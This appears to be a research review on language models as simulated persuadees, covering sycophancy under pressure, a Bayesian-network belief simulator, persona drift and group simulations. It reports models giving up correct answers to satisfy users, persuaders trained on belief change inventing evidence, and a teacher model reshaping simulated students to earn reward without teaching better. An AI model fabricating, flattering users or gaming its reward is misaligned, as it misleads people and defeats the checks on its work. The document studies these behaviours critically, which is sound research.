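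There is less direct evidence that models cling to wrong first answers than that they abandon right ones. The closest evidence is from the studies described earlier, in which some models conformed to a unanimous group in only about 10% of cases and digital twins moved less than half as far as the people they copied. Most of the models tested under repeated pressure are also old. Huang and colleagues included no frontier models and left open whether their results hold at that scale.

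### Facts, opinions and characters

A model that abandons the correct answer to a yes-or-no factual question has made a mistake, but someone who changes their mind about lab-grown meat has not necessarily made one. People also choose wrong answers under pressure, as the quiz takers did when Claude steered them away from the right option. Their results cannot serve as a human benchmark for those of Huang and colleagues, because the quiz takers were not necessarily sure of their answers initially, and nobody has tested people with the same questions and messages.

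Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, give some evidence that success on one kind of persuasion task does little to predict success on another. They compared the same fifteen models as persuaders on nine automated tests. One test, adapted from Bozdag and colleagues, involved convincing a simulated persuadee of a debatable claim, and another involved convincing it of a falsehood. Across the eight tests with reliable scores, the average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

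The tests disagree partly because some models refuse to manipulate, and a refusal counted as a failure to persuade. The tests would still not agree closely if refusals were left out. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation agreed neither with these nor with each other. The pattern is tentative because there are so few tests, and it concerns persuaders more than persuadees. Still, it is a reason not to use a model's willingness to accept a false fact as a measure of how easily it changes its opinions.

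Some of the apparent gullibility may also be reasonable. The prompt that Huang and colleagues used to generate persuasive messages allowed made-up facts. One message claimed that a "National Institute of Genetics" had documented cases of identical twins of different sexes. A reader who cannot look anything up and has no reason to suspect a lie should give such a report some weight. People can sometimes check such claims, and they know that strangers lie. Persuaders also learn to invent evidence when they are trained only to change beliefs. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), such training more than quadrupled the number of fabrications per game.

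The models in these tests mostly answered as assistants with their own knowledge, but a simulated user has to stay in character, and the character's beliefs exist only in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that a model's role matters, since all eight of their models accepted fewer replies as observers than as the poster. A model that firmly defends the boiling point of water may give way more easily when it plays a stranger who dislikes penalty shootouts. The assistant's knowledge could also make a character resist a false claim more than the person would. The stress tests don't show which effect is stronger.

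A conversation does not alter a model's parameters, so a changed answer lasts only as long as the conversation stays in the prompt. People in the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, still held their new view two months later, after forgetting much of what the chatbot had said. In the firefighter experiment, people kept believing the story they had made up even after reading the debriefing. A model processes the false evidence and the retraction in full every time it answers. It might follow the retraction more faithfully than a person would, or treat the evidence as still relevant because it is still in the prompt.

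Huang and colleagues made the difference larger by removing the model's replies from the history. A person who has told a persuader "no" three times remembers it, and may stay with that answer to be consistent. The models saw four messages arguing for the wrong answer but none of their own objections. A simulated user in a normal conversation sees its earlier replies, so it might resist for longer, or concede once and not change back.

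### Whether persuaded models act differently

A stated change of mind may be mere compliance. One way to check is to see what the model does next, as Akbulut and colleagues did with people by offering them the chance to donate money. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent first gave its position on a controversial claim, for instance about geoengineering, and then read an argument for the other side. It had to restate the new position in its own words and name one consideration it would apply in future. It then did an unrelated task, either writing a program or researching a topic online.

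In a separate part of the study, the researchers measured how often an agent changed its position and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1-nano changed and kept its new position in 63 to 69% of trials, depending on the tactic, but also in 52% of trials without any persuasion. Persuasion therefore raised the rate by only 12 to 18 percentage points. In another 29% of the trials without persuasion, GPT-4.1-nano changed its position and then changed back. Llama 3.1-8B changed its position more often without persuasion than with it. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the average belief of people in a control group barely moved.

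Jeong and colleagues then compared the later work of two groups of agents: those that had read a persuasive argument and those that had held a neutral conversation of similar length and structure. They also ran agents with no earlier conversation.

| Average per task | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time taken | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
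| Web research: websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time taken | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Jeong and colleagues compare the last two columns and conclude that persuasion carries over into later behaviour, since the agents spent 56% more time on web research and visited 16% more websites. But on every row, the persuaded agents are closer to those that had no earlier conversation than to those that had a neutral one, so the neutral conversation seems to have changed behaviour more than the persuasive one did. Jeong and colleagues note this similarity but still attribute the difference to persuasion.

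Two further results make that harder to accept. Agents behaved in broadly the same way afterwards whether or not they had changed their position. Combinations of persona and tactic that produced more lasting changes of position also did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour. The agents' work apparently changed because the persuasive text was present in the conversation, regardless of whether it had persuaded them.

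The stated changes may still have been sincere. We wouldn't expect a person who changed their mind about geoengineering to research diabetes or write code differently, so an unrelated task is a poor test. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the conversation and assigned the agent a position on the claim just before the web task. Agents told that they believed the claim made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they disbelieved it and 4.3 for those given a neutral text. Telling an agent what it believes can therefore change its behaviour on an unrelated task, which we wouldn't expect of people's beliefs.

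A better test would wait some time after the conversation, then give the simulated user a choice that depends on the claim, such as whether to sign a petition or move money between two funds. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people changed their stated opinions far more readily than they donated. A simulated user that did both equally readily would therefore be more consistent than people are, even if it really agreed in whatever sense a model can.

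## Belief measured after every turn of a conversation

The studies of repeated pressure show at which message a model gave way, but none recorded when people give way in the same conversations. Moore and colleagues collected that kind of record on PersuasionTrace, their platform for asking people for a rating after every message. They then ran the same procedure on three simulated persuadees: two plain language models and their Bayesian-network persuadee.

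### Where in the conversation people move

GPT-5 played the persuader. It argued for its assigned side in two to four short sentences per message, and its prompt allowed it to lie. Conversations had four exchanges, or up to ten if participants discussed a decision from their own lives. The human data cover 255 conversations from the first months of 2026, only nine of which were controls. Ratings moved significantly further towards the persuader's side than in the control group, whether people read the messages or heard them. But nine conversations are too few for a good estimate of how much ratings change without persuasion.

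The detailed traces come from 84 conversations, all about the claim "Social media are making people stupid". An algorithm sorted the traces into two groups by the shape and size of the change in belief. About half the participants barely changed their belief. The others shifted early and then drifted part of the way back.

The algorithm divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests, so the two groups may be the ends of one continuous range. Moore and colleagues say that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall, and that they would need more data to distinguish different paths. The evidence for the drift back is therefore tentative, and it comes from about forty people who each gave four ratings after the first. The finding that a large share of people hardly moved is easier to believe, because Pohl and colleagues also found that people often kept exactly the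 same stance.

Participants who started with more belief in the claim were more likely to move. This may be partly because GPT-5 argued against the claim with anyone who started above 50, and someone at 90 has more room to move down than someone at 55. Participants were also more likely to move in conversations with more emotional appeals. In a separate analysis of belief change, however, emotion and reasoning made no clear difference, while GPT-5's attempts to build its own credibility were associated with less change. Both analyses are small, and GPT-5 may have tried to build credibility because the participant wasn't changing their mind. Still, the result does not support the weight that language models placed on credibility in the ChangeMyView study.

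Moore and colleagues note that asking for a rating after each message might encourage people to settle on a number and stay there, which would exaggerate the share who barely move. A group that gave ratings only at the beginning and end would show how large this effect is. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers told participants in advance that they would talk to an AI system or revealed this afterwards. Trust in AI affected how far people moved in the conspiracy experiments, so a simulated persuadee should have the same information as the people it is copying.

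A second study, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tracked people's stances turn by turn without interrupting them. It analysed 166 conversations in which a chatbot took the opposite side from the participant on a controversial question, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers. GPT-4.1 read successive messages and labelled whether the speaker's stance had changed. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and judged about 90% to be right.

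The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the chatbot. Yet people's own ratings, compressed to a five-point scale, moved by an average of 0.87 points in either direction after talking to the standard chatbot, only slightly more than the 0.75 points in a control group that had only read a statement. People apparently made some concessions early in the conversation and then ended near where they began, which fits the partial return in the PersuasionTrace data. Some of the early concessions may also have been mere compliance.

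Language models' own stated positions are less settled. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge model labelled a model's position at each of five turns under pressure from a user. Only 31.5% of 289 conversations ended with the label they started with. The comparison with people is loose because models often began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, so any opinion they gave later counted as a change.

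### How the network persuadee updates its beliefs

The Bayesian network starts with a claim and four related beliefs. A language model proposes the beliefs and draws arrows between them. For the claim about social media, one belief is that algorithmic feeds shorten attention spans, and another is that short attention spans and misinformation impair thinking. The arrows run from the first belief to the second and from the second to the claim. Each of the five statements can be true or false, which gives 32 combinations. A second language model estimates how likely a randomly chosen American adult is to hold each combination, and these probabilities determine how strongly each belief affects the others.

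When a message arrives, a language model splits it into at most five arguments or appeals. For each one, the model records which beliefs it concerns and how relevant it is to each. The model also scores each one for reasoning, emotion and credibility, and judges on a scale from 0 to 1 whether it helps or hurts the persuader's case.

The next step is arithmetic. For an argument $a$ and a belief $n$, the program calculates

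$$f_{a,n} = \frac{\phi_a}{3}\, r_{a,n}, \qquad u_a = 2(p_a - 0.5)$$

where $\phi_a$ is the argument's rhetorical force, $r_{a,n}$ its relevance to the belief, and $p_a$ the judgement of whether it helps the persuader. If the argument helps, the program applies a factor of

$$1 + f_{a,n}\, u_a$$

to the odds of the belief, and if it hurts, it divides by the corresponding amount. A neutral argument has $p_a = 0.5$ and changes nothing.

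Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network contains only the claim that social media are making people stupid and one belief, that feeds shorten attention spans. The persuadee gives the belief a probability of 0.40. The claim has a probability of 0.80 if the belief is true and 0.30 if it is false, so it starts at 0.50. The persuader says that heavy users of social media can no longer finish a newspaper article. The program gives this argument a force of 1.5, a relevance of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.9, so $f$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.8, and the factor is 1.4.

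| Belief about feeds | Claim about social media | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling to a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.32 | 0.448 | 0.386 |
| True | False | 0.08 | 0.112 | 0.097 |
| False | True | 0.18 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| False | False | 0.42 | 0.420 | 0.362 |

The probability of the belief rises from 0.40 to 0.48. The two rows in which the claim is true now add up to 0.54, so the persuadee's rating goes from 50 to 54, although the persuader never mentioned stupidity.

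A language model writes the reply only after the program has calculated the rating, so a polite reply cannot raise it. The model's prompt contains the updated beliefs, the arguments found in the message and a description of how susceptible the character is to logic, emotion and authority. It also includes instructions to concede or object accordingly without stating any numbers. The plain persuadees write the reply and the rating together, so a habit of agreeing can affect both.

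The rule differs in some ways from how people change their minds. Nothing in it pulls a belief back towards its starting point, so as long as the persuader's arguments keep scoring as helpful, the network should move in one direction, slowing only near the ends of the scale. It would not show the partial return that some participants did. The published equations also have no term for repetition, so the same good argument made twice would apparently count twice. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that avoids this by keeping only the stronger of two similar arguments.

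Some versions of the network are very hard to move. Moore and colleagues calculated how much effort it would take to shift the claim by 0.1 from 2,700 starting states. In 344 of them, about 13%, either no single belief could shift it in the right direction or the effort exceeded the limit they had set. The network can therefore simulate some people who resist persuasion, though Moore and colleagues don't test whether these resemble the half of people who barely moved.

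### Five comparisons with plain models

One of the two plain persuadees reports only its agreement with the claim, and the other also rates the related beliefs in the network. The table shows how all three simulators did on the five comparisons.

| | People | Network | Plain model | Plain model that also rates related beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged human-likeness (0–100) | 80 | 81 | 64–65 | 64–65 |
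| Replay error (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | No data | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim | No data | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Repeater's rank among six persuaders | No data | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

A language model gave each persuadee a human-likeness score after reading the conversation, the persuadee's ratings, and the change after each message. The human scores used for comparison came from the 32 conversations about standard political and social claims. The network scored about as well as people, and the plain models scored roughly 16 points lower.

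The judge had no examples of how real people's ratings move, so its scores reflect its own idea of human behaviour. Research on writing style suggests how far to trust such scores. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a GPT-5 Mini judge rated how much messages sounded like a user's. It gave real users' messages an average of 4.07 out of 5 and imitations 2.94, so it could tell them apart. The researchers also steered a simulator's writing in steps, and both the judge's and human raters' scores rose with each step. But the judge scored lower than people overall, and on one of three aspects of style its score rose only from 1.02 to 1.50, while the human score rose from 2.18 to 3.32.

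If the judge in PersuasionTrace behaves similarly, it is probably right that the network seems more human than the plain models. The near-tie between 81 and 80 is much weaker evidence, because a judge can rank simulators correctly and still misjudge how far apart they are. The judge also sees the ratings, which may affect its scores more than the messages do. It can easily mark down a persuadee whose agreement jumps from 3 to 92 after a single unsupported sentence, however natural the replies are.

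The replay test uses the 84 conversations about social media. Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a participant's recorded beliefs, ran it three times, and compared the outcome with that of a person who began with similar beliefs. The error score averages the errors in the final rating of the claim, the final ratings of the related beliefs, and how far the related beliefs changed. Two-thirds of the score therefore concerns the related beliefs.

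The three simulators differ by at most 0.0025, too little to separate them, and their small lead over the human comparison may not mean much, as explained earlier. Like the Reddit study, the paper reports no score for a simulator that never changes its mind, which might score well here. When Yang and colleagues replayed 2,495 human discussion records through their own system, they found only modest gains across all participants together, because many people kept their views or changed them for reasons the arguments did not capture.

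The symmetry test pairs two conversations about the same claim. In one, the persuadee starts near 0 and the persuader argues for the claim. In the other, it starts equally near 1 and the persuader argues against. The score is the average difference between the two movements, ignoring direction. In an example from Moore and colleagues, the claim is that people with criminal convictions should be allowed to vote again. The plain model that also rates related beliefs rose from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, but stayed at its starting point of 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against. This looks like a model anchor, a position towards which the model drifts whatever stance the researcher assigned.

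An asymmetry that large is implausible for the public, but the ideal score is not zero, because some claims have better arguments on one side and people would move further in that direction. Without human data, we can't tell whether the network's 0.077 is closer to the truth than the plain model's 0.154. A simulator that moves less also tends to score lower, and one that never moved would score zero. The network's update rule is symmetric by design, so equally strong arguments for and against the persuader's position change the odds by the same factor, in opposite directions. Its low score shows that the language model supplying its arguments introduced little bias, but isn't evidence of realism.

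### A persuader who only repeats the claim

For the fourth comparison, Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a program that repeated the same sentence every turn, saying either that the proposition was true or that it was false. People should presumably move less when they hear no reasons. On average, the network moved 0.069 less with the repeater than with GPT-5, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while the plain models moved about 8 and 10 points more.

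In one case, the plain model's agreement with the claim "Governments should have the right to censor the Internet" started at 0.027. It rose to 0.030 with GPT-5's arguments and to 0.92 with the repeated sentence. Repetition also moved the plain models more than GPT-5's arguments did on average, but a single case does not show how common such large jumps are.

The paper does not explain the difference. The models may have treated the sentence as information about the right answer, since an assistant learns during post-training to accept what the user states and work from there. A bare statement that a proposition is true resembles an instruction more than an argument does, so a model may be less likely to evaluate it. Some of the models Huang and colleagues tested also gave up many of their correct answers after a first message that gave no reasons.

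The network's good result follows mostly from how it works. Under the instructions for splitting up messages, mere assertions do not count as reasoning and a message without arguments should produce an empty list, so the repeated sentence has little or no force. If the rhetorical force cannot exceed 3, as the division by 3 suggests, even a strong argument can at most double the odds of a belief. Going from 0.027 to 0.92 multiplies the odds by about 400, so the persuader would need about nine of the strongest possible arguments aimed directly at the claim. These rules prevent the absurd jumps, but because they make passing the test almost certain, the result cannot show that people follow them.

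Moore and colleagues did not have people talk to the repeater, but earlier research gives a rough idea of how people would respond. Repetition does sway people on factual questions. They tend to rate repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times, and the more often participants saw a statement, the truer they rated it.

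Repetition makes opinions seem only slightly truer to people, and the effect depends on whether they first label statements as facts or opinions. In *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023), 186 people sorted statements by topic, played Tetris for five minutes and then rated how true old and new statements were from 1 to 7. Social and political opinions they had already seen averaged 4.83 and new ones averaged 4.71, a difference of 2% of the scale. In another experiment, participants first labelled each statement as a fact or an opinion, and repetition then made no meaningful difference to these opinions (4.18 against 4.14).

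Those participants saw statements on a list, while the plain models faced someone insisting on a claim. A person facing that would know the claim was contested, so the experiment with labels is the closer match. People might also find the persuader ridiculous and move away from the claim. But it is hard to imagine most of them going from rejecting internet censorship to strongly supporting it.

One result from the conspiracy experiments is closer to the test. When the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 7.1 points less than in the standard version, almost the same as the network's difference of 6.9. The match is partly luck, because the AI in the conspiracy experiments could still hold a conversation, the topics were different, and Moore and colleagues counted movement in either direction. The direction of the difference is better evidence than its size, since people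 and the network both moved less without reasons, while the plain models moved more.

### How the choice of simulator changes the winner

Developers often use simulated persuadees to compare persuaders. Moore and colleagues tested how much such comparisons depend on the simulator by running six persuaders against all three simulators. The persuaders were the repeater, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each combination of persuader and simulator had 405 conversations of four exchanges, covering 27 claims and five ranges of starting belief.

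The repeater came second against the plain model and last against the network. It came first, ahead of all five language models, against the plain model that also rated related beliefs. Gemini was also much less persuasive against the network than against the plain models, so the repeater was not the only persuader whose results changed.

A developer using a plain model would have concluded that repeating a sentence four times is the best or second-best way to change someone's mind. This error would also affect training if the simulator supplied the training signal. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a persuader on how a simulated persuadee's beliefs shift after each turn. If the persuadee were as suggestible as these plain models, the persuader could earn high rewards without making an argument.

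The reversal shows that at least one of the rankings is wrong, more likely those from the plain models, since they placed the repeater high. The network's order of the other five persuaders may still be wrong too. The network favors arguments that its language model can identify and connect to one of four beliefs, so building rapport over several turns or raising a consideration outside those beliefs does little to improve a persuader's score. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the network leaves out trust between the two parties and threats to a person's identity, both of which could matter a great deal in a real conversation. The network also needs a new set of beliefs and probabilities for every claim, all generated by language models, and people may differ in which beliefs they connect to a claim.

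Testing the same persuaders on people would settle more than testing them on another simulator. The easiest first step would be to compare the repeater with a real persuader. If individual changes vary as much as they did in the conspiracy experiments, with a standard deviation of about 21 points, a study with about 140 people talking to each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference. Ranking the five language models would take many more people, about 770 per model for the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two of them.

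## Personas: whether they last and whether they matter

The network persuadee stores its beliefs outside the language model, so they can't fade as the conversation goes on. Most simulated users have only a description at the start of the prompt, and each new message pushes it further back. The model may gradually stop playing the character, which researchers call persona drift. Or it may stay in character but react to arguments much as it would without the persona.

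### Debaters who drift towards the model's own view

Early evidence of drift comes from simulated political debates. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats who disagreed about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent from each party then debated a topic with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American" and whose views therefore revealed the model's own leaning. After each round, the agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. These ratings stayed out of the conversation, so no agent saw its earlier answers.

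The default agent kept its position and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. It leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans moved the most on the other topics. Persuasion could explain this, since the Republican faced two agents who disagreed with it, but Republicans who talked only to each other also became more moderate. People in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England grew further apart after discussing policy with their own side.

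The researchers then kept the life stories but changed the model. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers that a partisan agent had given to general political questions. After training on Republican answers, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. The agents were therefore drifting towards positions set by the model.

These models are old, and the debaters rated themselves. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposes using an outside judge instead, and later work shows that the choice of rater matters.

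### What the model reports and what observers see

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, asked seven models to play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They chose ADHD because it differs from how models usually behave and because psychologists have a validated questionnaire for it, with one form for the person and another for an observer. Each model talked for 18 turns with a partner that only listened and asked simple questions. Three of the models also filled in the observer's form for these conversations, without seeing the persona description.

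On a scale from 0 to 36, the self-ratings of personas with severe ADHD rose by 0.2 points between the sixth turn and the last, while observers' ratings fell by 3.5. For moderate ADHD, self-ratings did not change and observers' ratings fell by 2.4. The observers' ratings seem reliable, since their averages closely matched those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts. With no persona at all, the models' self-ratings were 14.7, while observers rated them 2.2. A model's questionnaire answers can therefore describe traits that hardly show in its writing.

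That is a problem for persuasion studies, most of which ask the simulated user to report its own stance, because the report may still match the description in the prompt after the replies have stopped matching it. Three differences could each explain why the debaters' self-ratings moved and these did not: the debaters ran on older models, they faced arguments, and they rated opinions instead of symptoms.

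*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The persona was a student telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated each stretch of four turns for symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers also tried reminding the model of its character during the conversation.

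| What the model received during the conversation | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A fixed two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full description again, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| An instruction written for whatever had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The last method cut the rate of decline by 87% once it could take effect, but ratings still ended almost eight points lower because much of the loss came earlier. Without reminders, ratings fell by 20 points in total. Eight of those were lost between the fourth and eighth turns, and the other 12 after that, at about 2.4 points per four turns. Most conversations on PersuasionTrace last eight turns, or four exchanges, so drift can be well under way in an ordinary persuasion experiment.

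Neither study had people with ADHD hold the same conversation, so some of the decline may be realistic. A real student who has already described the lost homework may also show fewer symptoms in the last few messages than in the first. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), observers saw the decline in unscripted conversations but not in scripted ones, which suggests that it depends partly on how the conversation develops.

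### Training a model to stay in character

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) was motivated by failures in which simulated people changed under the influence of their conversation partners. Simulated patients with depression became cheerful after a few turns of therapy. In earlier research, a teacher model influenced simulated students to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so it could earn rewards without teaching better.

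To measure such failures, the researchers had a judge model decide whether two pieces of text are consistent, scoring 1 if they are and 0 if not. For a description $P$ and the simulated user's replies $r_1, \dots, r_T$, two of their scores are

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The first score is the share of replies that fit the character's description. The second is the share that contradict no earlier reply, and because of the minimum, a single contradiction is enough to fail. For the third, a model answers questions about the character using only the conversation so far, and the judge compares its answers with those the description gives.

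Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using the first score as the reward. The score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. The judge agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, but the raters agreed little. The paper gives two different averages for their agreement, kappas of 0.30 and 0.06, and both suggest that people don't share a clear idea of what counts as inconsistent.

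In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) later questioned the trained model alongside seven other kinds of simulated person and 63 real people. An interviewer model asked 50 questions, many of them based on the previous answer, and then repeated the first ten. The trained model's replies were free of contradictions 96% of the time, compared with 94% for people. But it gave a substantive answer to only 20% of the questions, while people did so for 86%, so it had fewer chances to contradict itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this small model was trained for three particular roles and most of the other simulated people ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

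Training on records of real speakers may also help personas last. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, measured how easily a classifier could tell who was speaking early and late in a simulation. Between the two points, this measure changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for trained ones. The change was smaller for trained models in 12 of 18 comparisons, but a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about one time in eight.

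### Whether the character changes how persuadable the model is

Even a stable persona is of little use here unless it changes the model's reactions the way it would change a person's. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) first compared political personas with human benchmark data. The personas captured the broad leanings of each party, but they varied too little within each party and repeated ideological stereotypes. The researchers then ran 1,080 dialogues between agents with different Big Five personality profiles (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to see which rhetorical strategies worked on which profiles.

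The combinations of personality and strategy produced the patterns that theory predicts, but the simulated users' beliefs shifted more than people's do and varied too little within groups. The match with theory is weaker support than it seems, because a language model was presumably trained on the theory and can play an agreeable person who agrees without reproducing the reasons why agreeable people do. The size of the shifts and the variation within groups are harder to get right from a textbook. Too little variation is a particular problem for testing whether a system manipulates susceptible users, because the simulation leaves those users out.

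*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), a study of attitudes to the environment, also found exaggerated shifts. When the persuader personalised its messages, models given real participants' personas shifted by 7.5 points more than the participants did, and models given invented personas shifted by 11.1 points more. Real personas reduced the exaggeration, but most of it remained.

The wording of a persona can have large effects. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compares simulated partisans with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Agents given the full persona description showed a larger gap in warmth between their own party and the other than survey respondents did. Every agent called the other party's supporters hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing one marker of hostility between the parties from the description brought the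 gap down to the survey value, and removing more took it below that. No version matched all three survey benchmarks at once.

In several simulations, personality appeared to affect how easily agents were persuaded, but the evidence is thin. In *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2024), agents high in agreeableness and neuroticism changed their beliefs by an average of 1.09 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.83 for other agents. The paper presents this as consistent with human research. These averages match 12/11 and 10/12, so the groups may have had only about a dozen agents each, and the difference could then easily be chance. In *ScioMind* (2026), open-minded agents with weak anchoring changed their opinions three to four times as often as closed-minded agents with strong anchoring. But anchoring strength is a setting that controls how firmly an agent holds its opinion, so the difference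 was partly built into the simulation.

Demographic traits do no better. *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) reports that models playing urban, rural, male, female, young and old people resembled those groups in how often they fell for misinformation. However, only two people from each group judged the claims after reading persuasive texts. Agreement between models and people on individual claims was moderate for GPT-3.5 (a correlation of 0.41) and close to zero for one of the two other models (0.03). This fits the Reddit study, where leaving demographics out of the prompt hardly changed the average error.

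### The trait that the description leaves out

These results may be weak because the personas describe the wrong traits. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which one character asks another to make a choice, such as whether to marry. Each persona gave only the respondent's age, gender and relationship to the questioner. Annotators then listed the missing traits most likely to decide the answer, about 3.5 per question.

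Five language models did the same task and chose different traits from people. A quarter of the traits that people listed concerned relationships, such as how close the two characters were, compared with 3 to 14% for the models. Goals made up 11 to 21% of the models' traits, compared with 4% for people. Su and colleagues conclude that people explain choices through social ties and models through aims. The gap is large, but people's answers are a loose standard, since only 59% of one annotator's traits matched another's. The questions also come from sitcoms, where relationships drive most of the plot. The researchers did not test whether adding the missing traits makes a simulation more accurate.

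The details included in a persona could plausibly matter for simulating persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, belief change was 2.1 points larger for each step up in trust in AI. If that link holds across the whole seven-point scale, people at the top moved about 13 points more than people at the bottom, a gap about as large as the average effect. A persona that gives only age, sex and job leaves out trust in AI, so the model has to guess it.

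Another trait worth recording is how often someone has changed their mind. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) builds profiles from Reddit users' histories and treats people with a more mixed record of stances as easier to persuade. This measure has the advantage of coming from the person's own behaviour, unlike the resistance that some developers write into profiles by hand. But someone who answers carelessly and ignores other people's arguments could also have a mixed record.

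### Telling drift from a change of mind

A simulated user that matched its description perfectly would never change its mind about anything in the description. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. Suppose a simulated patient's description says that she avoids parties, and after ten of her twenty replies a therapist persuades her to go to one. If the judge marks all her later replies as inconsistent with the description, she scores 0.50. A patient who refuses to listen scores 1.00. A third patient, whom nobody tries to persuade, forgets halfway through that she avoids parties and also scores 0.50. Training on this score therefore discourages being persuaded as much as forgetting.

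Other measures have the same problem. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivations before and during a conversation, and measures how far the meaning of the answers has moved, so a successful argument would register as drift. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only facts such as age and job. They leave out values and preferences because these often seem to conflict in real people. This suggests that in persuasion studies, a simulated user's age, history and manner should stay fixed through a short conversation, while its opinion on the topic should be free to change. A researcher could score the fixed traits for consistency and compare the changes in opinion with people's belief updates.

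The division also affects how to use reminders. Repeating the full description slows drift, but if the description includes "you oppose a universal basic income", the reminder restates the old opinion just after the persuader has argued against it. A safer reminder would leave out the opinion under discussion or update it to the latest one.

Even then, the opinion itself can drift, as it did for Taubenfeld's Republican personas. Running each persona through three conversations, with a persuader for the claim, a persuader against it and a neutral partner, would help separate drift from persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona starts each conversation at 50, rises 16 points with the persuader for the claim and falls 4 with the one against it. Half the difference between these changes, 10 points, is movement towards the persuader's side. Half their sum, 6 points, is a rise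 that occurs whichever side the persuader takes. If the rating also rises 6 points in the neutral conversation, that rise is drift. If it stays at 50, the arguments for the claim were probably more convincing than those against it, and people might react the same way.

The neutral conversation needs to be as long as the others, because drift grows with length. Repeating the test on a second model with different leanings would show how much of the remaining asymmetry comes from the model. Finding out whether the 10 points are realistic requires having people go through the same three conversations.

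## Group simulations and the pull towards agreement

Drift can also spread between simulated people when many of them exchange views. Researchers run such groups to study how opinions polarise or misinformation spreads, and the groups very often end up agreeing. The members may have persuaded one another, as people sometimes do, or they may have drifted to the same view because they all run on the same model.

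### Three classic updating rules

Social scientists simulated groups long before language models existed, by treating an opinion as a number and updating it with a formula. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people average:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to person $j$. Each person's weights add up to 1 and can include a weight on their own opinion. A connected group that follows this rule eventually agrees on a weighted average of its starting opinions, and the people others trust most count for more in that average.

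The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness:

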